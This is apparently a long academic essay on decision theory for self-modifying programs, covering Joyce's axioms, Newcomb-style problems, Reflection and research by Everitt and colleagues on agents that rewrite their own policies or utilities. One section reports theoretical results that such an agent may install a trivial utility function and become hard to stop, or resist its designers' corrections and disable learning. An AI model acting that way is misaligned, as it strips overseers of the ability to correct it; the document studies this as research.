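The two methods differ for an agent that is not quite sure its opponent is a copy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.45 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.05 to each universe where only one of them defects. If the agent conditions on cooperating, the other has a 90% chance of cooperating too (0.45/0.5 = 0.9). Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent that intervenes assigns a 50% chance to the other cooperating, whichever act it considers, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

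Neither player's act affects the other's in any of these universes. The connection exists only in the agent's beliefs, because it doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing a universe's probability with the probability it would have if the agent's beliefs about its own policy and its environment were independent. Here, the universe where both cooperate has a probability of 0.45, whereas independence would give it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the beliefs were independent, the agent would behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior that favours simple universes always creates some connection on average, because a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe.

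They also prove that in repeated games, if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match what happens. Such an equilibrium can involve cooperation between twins, unlike a Nash equilibrium of the one-round dilemma, where each player's strategy is best with the other's held fixed. The theorem doesn't show that twins will always cooperate.

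Whether the twins keep cooperating depends on what each believes about defecting, an act it almost never performs. Suppose an agent has become nearly certain that it and its twin will cooperate, so cooperating is worth about 2. If m is the probability that the twin defects given that the agent does, defecting is worth m × 1 + (1 − m) × 3 = 3 − 2m. The agent keeps cooperating only if m is above 0.5. If it thinks a defection would most likely reveal a policy the two share, m is high and cooperation is stable. If it thinks a defection would more likely come from a random fault in its hardware, m is low and it expects to do better by defecting.

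## Do Joyce's axioms hold when one act is to rewrite the decision procedure?

Suppose a program can choose tonight which code will run tomorrow. One of its acts is "install r", where r is another decision procedure. Applying Joyce's axioms to this act is again an inference. The act fits his framework easily enough, because "install r" describes a physical event, the writing of r into the program's memory, and so can be a proposition in the algebra and a supposition. Problems arise because the successor may have different beliefs and desires from the program that installs it.

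### Beliefs about the successor

Axiom 3, which Joyce calls Conditional Rationality, requires an agent's beliefs under a supposition to obey the same laws as its ordinary beliefs. A faulty procedure r might assign probability 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to dry weather, which sum to more than 1. If supposing "install r" meant adopting r's beliefs, the agent would violate the axiom merely by considering r.

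But the program only has to ask what would be so if it installed r, and it answers with its own beliefs. If it thinks rain is 30% likely whichever code it runs, then:

- P(rain‖install r) = 0.3
- P(dry‖install r) = 0.7
- P(the successor gives rain 0.7 and dry weather 0.5‖install r) = 1

These beliefs are coherent, although the third is about an incoherent successor. The same is true of preferences. Suppose r has circular preferences and will pay $1 for each of three swaps that together leave it where it started. The program can rank "install r" as $3 worse than keeping its present code without having circular preferences itself.

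Axiom 7, which ties preferences to beliefs across suppositions, depends on the same distinction. Suppose a fair coin pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, and r wrongly assigns heads a probability of 90%. The program judges heads equally likely whichever code it supposes itself to run, so Axiom 7 requires it to value the gamble equally under both suppositions. If it valued the gamble at $5 under its present code and $9 under r, it would violate the axiom by basing its likelihood judgments on its own beliefs but its preferences on r's.

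Axioms 1 and 2 cause little trouble. Supposing "install r" makes it certain that r is in place, but not that r will do what its designer intended. Axiom 4 is more demanding because the program must compare any two likelihoods, including the likelihoods that two candidate procedures will ever produce an answer. A logically omniscient program would know which procedures stop, but no real program can work this out for every procedure, even by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that an agent revising itself by computable steps, however many times, still cannot settle the question for all programs with the same resources.

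Erasing the program raises a smaller difficulty. Joyce's official version of Axiom 3 does not allow an agent to be indifferent among all propositions under a supposition. But if a program cares only about money it will earn, and one of its acts permanently wipes its memory, every outcome of that act is worth zero, so the program is indifferent among them. Any act with a single guaranteed payoff has the same problem. A small chance that the erasure fails is enough to give the outcomes different values, which would also link erasure to the program's other acts, as Axiom 6 requires.

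### Desires that change with the code

Axiom 5 contains a clause that Joyce calls Invariance of Basic Desires, which says that a fully described outcome has the same value under every supposition. He includes it because he thinks that supposing something acts directly on beliefs and affects desires only through them.

A rewrite can change the agent's desires directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent whose utility is the reward it receives for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. The outcome "I install the new function and lose" is worth 0 by the agent's present utilities. If the agent switches to the new utilities when it supposes the installation, the same outcome is worth 1 under that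 supposition and 0 under the trivial supposition, which violates the axiom. The axiom therefore holds only if the agent judges the rewrite by its present utilities.

This does not stop every agent from installing the new function. Since Joyce's outcomes include the act, "install and lose" and "don't install and lose" are different outcomes. An agent could value the first at 1 and the second at 0 under every supposition and still satisfy the axiom, because it already prefers having a contented successor to winning at chess. To exclude such an agent, we have to assume that its utilities do not depend on which code or utility function it runs. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption modification-independence and extend it to the agent's beliefs, so what the agent expects to observe depends on its acts in the world but not on its modifications to itself.

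### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues study two models. In policy modification, the agent chooses at each step both an act in the world, such as a chess move, and the policy it will use for its next choice. In utility modification, it chooses a world act and its next utility function, and its successor does whatever is best by that function. Both models let the agent make any available modification at any time. This overstates what real agents can do, so a proof that such an agent will not harm itself also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

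Ordinary learning does not count as modification in these models. A Q-learning program changes its estimates as it gains experience, but it follows a single policy that maps histories to acts. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does modify its policy, by rewriting its source code after proving that the change is beneficial.

The agent's total utility is a discounted sum over steps. Each step contributes between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating this sum. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its acts. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its successor will do.

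Suppose the chess agent plays one game per step and wins 60% of its games. If it stopped caring about the result, it would win 10%. Each win is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, so winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of installing "everything is worth 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

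The realistic agent's 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the present game, which it still plays well, and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 for all the games its successor will play. That total is also what the agent would actually earn by its original standard.

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always install a utility function that constantly equals 1, since nothing can beat a utility of 1 at every step. They warn that such an agent could end up caring only about surviving and might be hard to stop.

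An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications that leave its present world act unchanged, so it may damage itself by accident. Suppose an unusual command raises the chess agent's chance of winning the present game from 60% to 61% but corrupts its code. The ignorant agent values the command at 0.61 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.01 and submits it. An agent that knows about self-modification and has an accurate model of the world can still make this mistake if it optimises the ignorant value function.

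The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every step the agent actually reaches, its current policy chooses an act that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. The proof works forward one step at a time. Every observation has positive probability in the model, so installing a successor that would act worse after some observation has lower expected utility than keeping the initial policy, and an optimal agent does not install it. The successor it does install acts optimally by the same standard, so the argument applies again at the next step.

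Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent, however they break ties. It still permits harmless rewrites, such as making the code faster without changing its behaviour, and successors that would behave badly in situations that never arise.

By the same reasoning, an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to stop the learning. Because random exploration usually lowers expected utility, a realistic agent may also disable it and so never correct its beliefs about untried acts.

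### Is tomorrow's choice an act or a state?

Tomorrow's act does not fit neatly into Joyce's division between acts and states. The program cannot perform it tonight, so it is not one of tonight's acts. Gibbard's condition requires the actual state to hold whatever the agent does, and tomorrow's act depends on which code the program installs, so it is not a state under that condition either.

One solution is to use conditional facts as states, such as "r would take the $10 bill if I installed it". Installing r does not make this true, since it is a fact about r. Such a state also fits Joyce's description of the states that CDT needs, which specify how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts. Suppose the program has not finished analysing r and assigns an 80% probability that r would take a $10 bill and a 20% probability that it would take a $5 bill. Installing r is then worth 0.8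 × $10 + 0.2 × $5 = $9.

This works only until r is running. What r would do is a state tonight, but tomorrow the successor has to decide it, and a credence of 0.8 about it becomes a credence about the successor's own act, of the kind Levi rejects. The agent therefore has to divide acts from states again at each decision, and Joyce's axioms don't relate one division to the next.

Everitt and colleagues can avoid the problem by assuming modification-independence. For any policy that rewrites itself, they define another that performs the same acts in the world without rewriting itself, and they prove that the two have the same value. A series of rewrites is then equivalent to choosing one fixed policy at the start. The equivalence can fail if other people respond to the agent's code, because they may treat two agents differently even when both behave the same way.

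### Why the acts cannot include every policy

We cannot let the program choose freely among all policies if policies can respond to the agent's earlier choices of policy. A policy maps every possible history to an act. If choosing a policy is part of an act, then histories contain policies, and there are more policies than acts with which to choose them.

A contrary policy shows why. Given the policy the agent chose at the first step, the contrary policy takes whichever of two boxes that policy would not take at the second step. If the agent can choose every policy, it can choose the contrary one, which must then take a different box from the one it takes. This is a contradiction. Counting the policies gives the same result. With N policies to choose from at the first step and two boxes at the second, there are 2^N ways to respond to the first choice, which is always more than N. For N =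 10, there are 1,024. Everitt and colleagues argue in terms of the sizes of infinite sets that the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself.

Their repair is to let the agent choose among names for policies. A name might be a string of zeros and ones that an interpreter runs as a program. Histories then contain names instead of policies, and some policies have no name. A programmer could still write code that simulates whatever program the agent chose and takes the other box. But if that code were given its own name, it would simulate itself endlessly and never reach a decision, so it does not define a complete policy.

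Everitt and colleagues prove that we can always add a name for an optimal policy, so the best policy need not be excluded because it is unnamed. Such a policy performs the best world acts and chooses itself again at every step. Adding the name changes the set of acts, but the policy remains optimal because, under modification-independence, value depends only on what the agent does in the world.

Named programs also fit Joyce's framework, since "install the program with this name" is an ordinary proposition. Given enough time, a fixed program could compute anything that a self-revising agent can. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves this by describing a simulator that stores the candidate programs, their test results and the current rule for improving them as ordinary data. Self-revision may still be useful, for instance by letting the agent look up answers that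 it previously had to work out slowly.

### Beliefs before and after a rewriting

Joyce's theorem applies to an agent at a single moment, so a program could satisfy every axiom today and again tomorrow yet hold completely unrelated beliefs on the two days. The axioms also don't determine what the program should believe after learning something new.

This gap matters when the program can rewrite its rule for updating beliefs. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists five parts that an agent might change: the hypotheses it can represent, its update rule, its rule for accepting edits, its memory and its reward. The paper argues that an agent free to change any of the first three can keep performing well for a time as later corrections become less effective.

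The usual principle for updating is conditionalisation. After learning E and nothing more, the agent's new credence in A should equal its old P(A|E). In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a further principle, called Reflection, about beliefs the agent expects to have:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

An agent that obeys Reflection treats its future self as an expert. If it is certain that it will later give rain a probability of 0.9, it gives rain a probability of 0.9 now. If it is unsure what it will believe, its present credence is the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it is to have them.

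Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose that a program thinks there is a 50% chance that its successor will give rain a credence of 0.9, but that rain is only 40% likely if this happens. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed in three steps:

1. The program sells a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if it rains. The sale is off unless the successor's credence turns out to be 0.9.
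2. The program accepts an even bet that pays it $0.25 if the successor's credence is 0.9 and costs it $0.25 otherwise.
3. If the successor's credence is 0.9, it buys back the ticket for $0.90.

The program has a net loss of $0.25 whether or not the successor's credence is 0.9. If it is, the program loses $0.50 on the ticket and wins $0.25 on the side bet. If it isn't, the program loses the side bet.

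Yet following Reflection can be absurd. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of exception. In David Christensen's example, you know that you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, you should already be 99% confident that you can. In another example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will forget the meal. Later you will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. Briggs also describes a student who expects to become a theist at a university where everyone thinks that people may choose their beliefs. The student should not treat enrolling there as evidence that God exists.

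Briggs does not discuss programs, but a program can easily be in comparable situations. It might install a faulty update rule, delete records to save space, or adopt a rule that starts from different assumptions. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his mind. Van Fraassen answered these critics with a more general treatment that does not rely on betting arguments.

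Briggs qualifies the principle so that an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalise on true evidence. The qualified principle follows from the laws of probability if the agent knows its own credences, will learn exactly one of its possible bodies of evidence, and is certain that conditionalising is the right way to update. An agent that is nearly certain of updating properly should nearly obey Reflection. Suppose a program learns that its successor has credence 0.9 in rain. The program thinks there is a 95% chance that the successor's code is sound, and that rain is 30% likely if the code is corrupt. Its own credence in rain should then be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87.

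On this account, the betting argument for Reflection reveals what Briggs calls self-doubt, without proving that the program's beliefs are incoherent. The program loses money because it has good reason to distrust its successor. The defence of Axiom 3 relied on the same distinction between beliefs about the successor and the successor's own beliefs. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) also restricts the original principle to favourable changes of belief, such as learning, and adds a backward-looking principle for unfavourable ones, such as forgetting. For software, this suggests that a successor with incomplete records could sometimes defer to its predecessor.

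Reflection governs what an agent should believe about its successor's opinions, but the agent may also have to choose how its successor will update. Suppose a program assigns rain a probability of 30%. Tomorrow a sensor will light up with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if not. Carrying an umbrella loses 2 units of utility and getting wet loses 10, so an agent should carry one if it thinks rain is more than 20% likely. If the successor conditionalises, its credence in rain will be 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, when the light is on, and 0.06/0.62, or about 10%, when it is off. It will carry an umbrella only when the light is on, for an expected loss of 0.38 × 2 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.36. If the successor ignores the sensor, it will always carry an umbrella, for a loss of 2. The current program therefore prefers the successor that conditionalises.

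This result holds more generally. For each possible signal, tonight's program weights each state by the probability of that state together with the signal. These weights are proportional to the probabilities a conditionalising successor would use after seeing the signal, so the two agree about what to do. A successor that moved to 50% instead of 63% when the light came on would do equally well here, because it would still carry the umbrella. The argument assumes that the program's present probabilities are trustworthy and that nobody responds to the rule itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that, in practice, a learner that picks update rules by their short-term success on limited evidence can overfit, choosing a rule that suited past data by chance.

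### When the agent makes small errors

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best act. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relax this assumption and study four kinds of error. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal acts, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly inaccurate beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

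Only the first kind can grow through self-modification. Suppose the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best available value. Because of discounting, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. This means only that δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1), a limit that grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could lose. With γ = 0.9 and every error set at 0.01, the maximum loss is 10 and the bounds are as follows.

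| Source of error | Largest expected loss of future value |
|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of acts | 0.01 at step 1, 0.08 at step 21, 0.68 at step 41, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utilities | 0.2 at any step |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 1.65 at any step |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the first bound. Each version of the agent installs the next. With these numbers, the first 66 versions choose the right act and all later versions choose the wrong one. The resulting loss is less than 0.01 when valued from the first step, but by step 67 the agent has lost everything it could still have gained.

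Excessive discounting can also lose an agent much of the available utility, although self-modification doesn't increase the loss. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It can have a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. Their correct values are 6.8 and 93.2.

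Errors in utilities, beliefs and discounting do not build up over time, because a perfect optimiser chooses successors that are optimal by the same mistaken standard. If an agent also chooses acts imperfectly, the bounds for all four kinds of error add together, and only the imperfect choice of acts can make the total grow over time.

Even without self-modification, an agent could follow a fixed policy that chooses correctly for 66 steps and wrongly ever after, and still be within 0.01 of optimal at the start. Tětek and colleagues get a better guarantee for agents that cannot modify themselves by assuming they are near-optimal at every step. An agent that rewrites itself may lose the process that kept each choice near-optimal. The paper's results describe the worst case, and the researchers do not claim that every self-modifying agent would decline this far. They suggest studying agents that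 know how error-prone they are, but point out that an agent's reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors.

The bound on imperfect choices is an average over what the agent might observe. In a variant of their example, a warning light comes on with probability 0.001, and the successor acts badly forever if it does. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, but the loss is 9 if the light comes on. For perfect optimisers, Tětek and colleagues recover the theorem about realistic agents, though they say it holds only with probability one, not in every possible case. The difference matters only if some observation has probability zero, since an optimal agent loses nothing by installing a successor that would respond badly to that observation. Both papers define beliefs to exclude such observations.

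### When the world responds to the code

Both sets of results about self-modifying agents assume modification-independence. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a forum post, describes a situation where this assumption fails. Your mother will pay for lunch if you change yourself so that eating animals repels you, and she can tell if you are lying. Whether she pays depends on your modification, not just on what you order.

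Suppose the lunch is worth 8 to you and you expect to lose 5 in pleasure by giving up meat. By your present utilities, you should accept. Once your mother has paid, your original policy would have you go back to eating meat, but your new one does not. Under the new policy, you therefore choose acts that are worse by your original standard, which the theorem about realistic agents rules out when its assumptions hold. You did nothing irrational, since you had to change your policy to get the lunch.

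Modification-independence can fail for utilities too. The post gives a first-person example of not wanting to want to kill people, even with a guarantee that the desire would never lead to any outward act. Joyce's theorem can accommodate both cases because the utility of an outcome can depend on what the agent installs, and his suppositions allow the installation to affect how other people respond.

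More recent work on self-improving software still makes similar assumptions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes that users' tasks come from the same distribution however the agent modifies itself, although people might well bring harder tasks to an improved agent. A predictor violates modification-independence more directly if it reads the code a program installs tonight and fills tomorrow's boxes accordingly. The guarantee for realistic agents therefore does not extend to a program preparing for Newcomb's problem.

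## Which decision procedure would a causal agent install in itself?

A program that runs CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If it can rewrite its code first, CDT may recommend installing a procedure that takes only one. The recommendation depends on whether the predictor has already read the code.

### Rewriting before and after the prediction

Suppose the predictor reads the program's code at midnight, fills the opaque box accordingly, and presents the boxes the next day. At 11 p.m., the program can keep CDT or install a one-boxing procedure. Applying Joyce's formula to this choice is again an inference. Whatever code the program leaves in memory will cause the prediction, so causal supposition lets the prediction vary with the installation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time:

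- installing one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- keeping CDT, and so two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

These are the values EDT assigns to one-boxing and two-boxing, but here they come from causal supposition. A causal program would pay up to $979,000 to rewrite itself.

At 1 a.m. the opaque box is already full or empty. Either way, an agent that rewrites itself to one-box at that point would get $1,000 less than it would by two-boxing.

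The program also has to replace the part of itself that decides on rewrites. If it installs one-boxing but still uses CDT to decide on later changes, it will switch back to two-boxing after midnight to gain $1,000. A predictor who reads all the code will foresee this and leave the box empty.

Suppose the program doesn't know whether the predictor has read its code, and let t be the probability that the predictor hasn't. Installing one-boxing then has an expected gain of 979,000t − 1,000(1 − t), which is positive if t is above 1/980, so even a program that is 99.8% sure the predictor has already read its code should install one-boxing.

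### The rule that CDT installs

An agent usually doesn't know which problems it will face, so it needs a rule that covers all of them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out which rule a CDT agent would choose. When rewriting itself, the agent judges each candidate by what installing it would cause. The best candidate is therefore the one that follows, in every later situation, the policy that had the highest causal expected utility at the time of rewriting. This assumes that other people respond only to what the new code would do.

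Ordinary CDT makes a new causal supposition at each decision and holds fixed everything that has happened by then, whereas the installed rule keeps using the suppositions from the time of rewriting. The program's utilities stay the same, but ordinary CDT treats more of the world as fixed over time. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in what CDT optimises, and CDT recommends preventing it.

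Suppose the program rewrites itself on Tuesday. One predictor, Ann, reads its code on Monday, and another, Bea, reads it on Wednesday. On Friday, they each offer the program an identical pair of boxes.

| Procedure | Ann's boxes | Bea's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | Take both | Take both |
| Rule that CDT installs on Tuesday | Take both | Take the opaque box only |
| EDT | Take the opaque box only | Take the opaque box only |

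By Friday, both predictions have been made, and the two predictors are equally reliable. The installed rule still treats them differently because the agent installed it on Tuesday, when doing so could influence Bea's prediction but not Ann's.

Copying has the same effect as reading the code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that uses CDT and will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier. Before the copying, the program rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it holds the other copy's choice fixed, so defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating and it doesn't rewrite itself. The two copies reason identically, so one would rewrite itself only if the other did too, but causal supposition leaves out this connection.

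In one blackmail case, the timing of the rewrite determines whether a program that follows CDT loses $100 million. A researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and a stock-trading program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. But if the program can rewrite itself before the researcher reads its code, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes it refuse to pay, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

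But suppose the researcher uses a copy of the program's original code to predict whether the program will rewrite itself and whether it will pay. Rewriting the running program doesn't alter the copy, so CDT treats the prediction as fixed. If the virus is coming anyway, a program that refuses to pay loses $150 million instead of $100 million. A program using CDT therefore never installs the refusal, even if it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains the original code. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the program might pay $49 million to avoid being patched to refuse. The researcher can foresee all this and releases the virus.

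Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot give a program CDT and rely on it to repair its own decision theory. A causal theorist could answer that the program has no influence over what an old copy of its code will do. An agent using a theory that treats the program and the copy as making one choice, such as functional decision theory, would install the refusal.

### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

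Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. A decision theory is self-recommending if, when an agent uses it to choose a decision theory, it is among the permissible choices. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that this counts against them. CDT fails the test at 11 p.m. in Newcomb's problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat passing the test as a condition of rationality, though a strict one. Their reason is that a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent.

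The charge that CDT is inconsistent is hard to sustain. The program chooses its code at 11 p.m. and its boxes the next day. Only the first choice affects whether the million is there, so a theory concerned with effects should treat the two choices differently. Joyce also uses expected utility to assess the results of decision procedures, so a causal theorist can hold both that two-boxing is the better act and that a program would do well to run code that never two-boxes.

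Gibbard, Harper, Lewis and Joyce all defend two-boxing. If Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, as causal theorists say, an agent who expects this may have good reason to make itself irrational.

Derek Parfit's best-known example of rational irrationality involves no predictor. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold inside, because the robber may kill the family to stop them reporting his car's number. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily mad, then tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to record the number. Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational even though it causes the man to act irrationally.

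Barnett agrees about the drug but denies that the later acts are irrational, since they belong to the best plan available. Once the robber has driven away, CDT recommends writing down the number, because the robber can no longer retaliate. Barnett's policy-based theory recommends not writing it down, as the plan requires. In 1994, David Gauthier also argued for choosing among whole policies. On this approach, if a policy is rational to adopt, the acts that carry it out are rational too.

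In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Demski and colleagues discuss, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10. A causal agent that could rewrite itself before the toss would install code that pays, provided the predictor bases its prediction on the new code. Anyone who thinks it irrational to hand over the money after heads has to deny that every act required by a rational policy is itself rational.

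Another defence of CDT relies on the Binding Principle. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to future acts. The principle seems to excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since a causal agent who can bind itself before the prediction will probably get the million. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that the principle has surprising implications for other debates, and rejects it.

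For software, the Binding Principle is a weaker defense of CDT than it first appears. In the blackmail case with the old copy, the program can bind itself, but under CDT, it should not. Because the bad result does not depend on an inability to bind, the principle cannot be used to excuse it.

Under Meacham's own proposal, the agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it always acts as it would have bound itself to act. It finds the strategy, covering all possible decision problems, that is best by its initial credences, and acts on it. Meacham takes the initial credences to be those the agent ought to have with no evidence. Barnett complains that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should keep deferring to them.

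EDT is not self-recommending either. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million on request. The researcher asks for the money if and only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. An evidential program pays when asked, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A program that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An evidential program that could rewrite itself beforehand would therefore make itself refuse.

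Whether a theory passes the test also depends on which agents the environment rewards. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the predictor gives the million to agents it believes are disposed to two-box. If the predictor looks for a disposition to two-box in the original problem, an agent that one-boxes there has a reason to change. Schwarz considers the two problems completely analogous. No theory could recommend itself in every environment, since an environment could punish agents for using that theory. Demski and colleagues therefore restrict the test to fair problems. By their standard, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, which the agent can avoid, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

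CDT's failure matters little if we want a standard for judging single acts. It matters more to a designer who wants to know how a self-modifying program will behave, because that behavior depends on when the program can first rewrite itself and on who already has its code.

### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Spohn (2012), who had been a committed two-boxer for decades, argued in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that CDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent has no chance to rewrite its decision procedure. He distinguishes the act from the decision, which he defines as the whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to the act, and points out that this state can have effects besides the act.

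Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, illustrates the point. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and you may then do as you like. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you decide tonight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Spohn therefore thinks that a rational person decides tonight to drink and does so tomorrow without reconsidering.

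Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act, deciding to one-box makes the million likely. With a 99% reliable predictor, deciding to one-box is worth 990,000 and deciding to two-box is worth 11,000. Installing code at 11 p.m. gives the same figures, because the installation influences the predictor just as the decision does in Spohn's account.

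An ordinary causal graph leaves out the decision and shows only the act and its surroundings. Spohn proves that removing a common cause from a graph generally requires adding a direct arrow between its effects. He draws this arrow from the act to the prediction. It means that one decision causes both, not that the act causes the earlier prediction. Spohn still counts himself a causal theorist because he ignores correlations that arise in other ways. In the smoking lesion case, he advises smoking unless the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, in which case a rational person would avoid having the desire.

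Ellery Eells had drawn a different graph in 1982, in which some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. Once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, they screen off the act from the prediction, and two-boxing is better. Spohn and Eells therefore disagree about whether the decision influences the predictor or only shares a cause with the prediction.

The obvious objection to Spohn is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating only when they see the boxes, after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals the commitment. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

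The reply needs a decision that is early enough to influence the predictor and still open. A deterministic program facing the boxes has no such decision, although it seems to fit the reply better than a person does because its code settled what it would do before the boxes appeared. If "the decision" means that code, the program can no longer choose it. If it means the program's current computation, that computation began after the prediction and did not cause it. Rewriting at 11 p.m. meets both conditions, and so does deciding on the night of the toxin offer. A program could also enforce Spohn's refusal to reconsider by deleting the code that would reopen the question.

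### Choosing a theory for a population

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that philosophers call one decision theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. Sjölander models an agent's decision theory as a variable, like its education or health, that an outsider could change. Sjölander then asks what the average utility would be if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow a given theory.

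In problems like the smoking lesion, a decision theory affects utility only through the act it selects. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well in these problems as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, provided agents' relevant beliefs are correct. EDT is such a theory under the same assumptions, so CDT does at least as well as EDT. Sjölander's proposed "personal decision theory" can do better by maximising each agent's own utility instead of the population average. Suppose 70% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the rest get the reverse. The average utility is 0.7 if everyone follows CDT, because everyone smokes, and 1 if everyone follows the personal theory. However, this requires each agent to know exactly how both options would turn out for it.

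Newcomb's problem differs because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Sjölander assumes that agents' relevant beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. CDT always collects x but reduces the chance of getting z by Δ, so

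average utility under CDT − average utility under EDT = x − zΔ

CDT therefore does better when Δ is below x/z. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. Personal decision theory also two-boxes, and it does exactly as well as CDT if the predictor treats followers of the two theories alike. Sjölander does not rule out that a randomising theory could beat all three.

Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor might forecast well from people's education because education influences which theory they follow. If a policymaker changed everyone's theory but not their education, the forecasts would stay the same, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better by $1,000. A predictor who watched eye movements or brain activity might respond to the change, and Δ could then be large.

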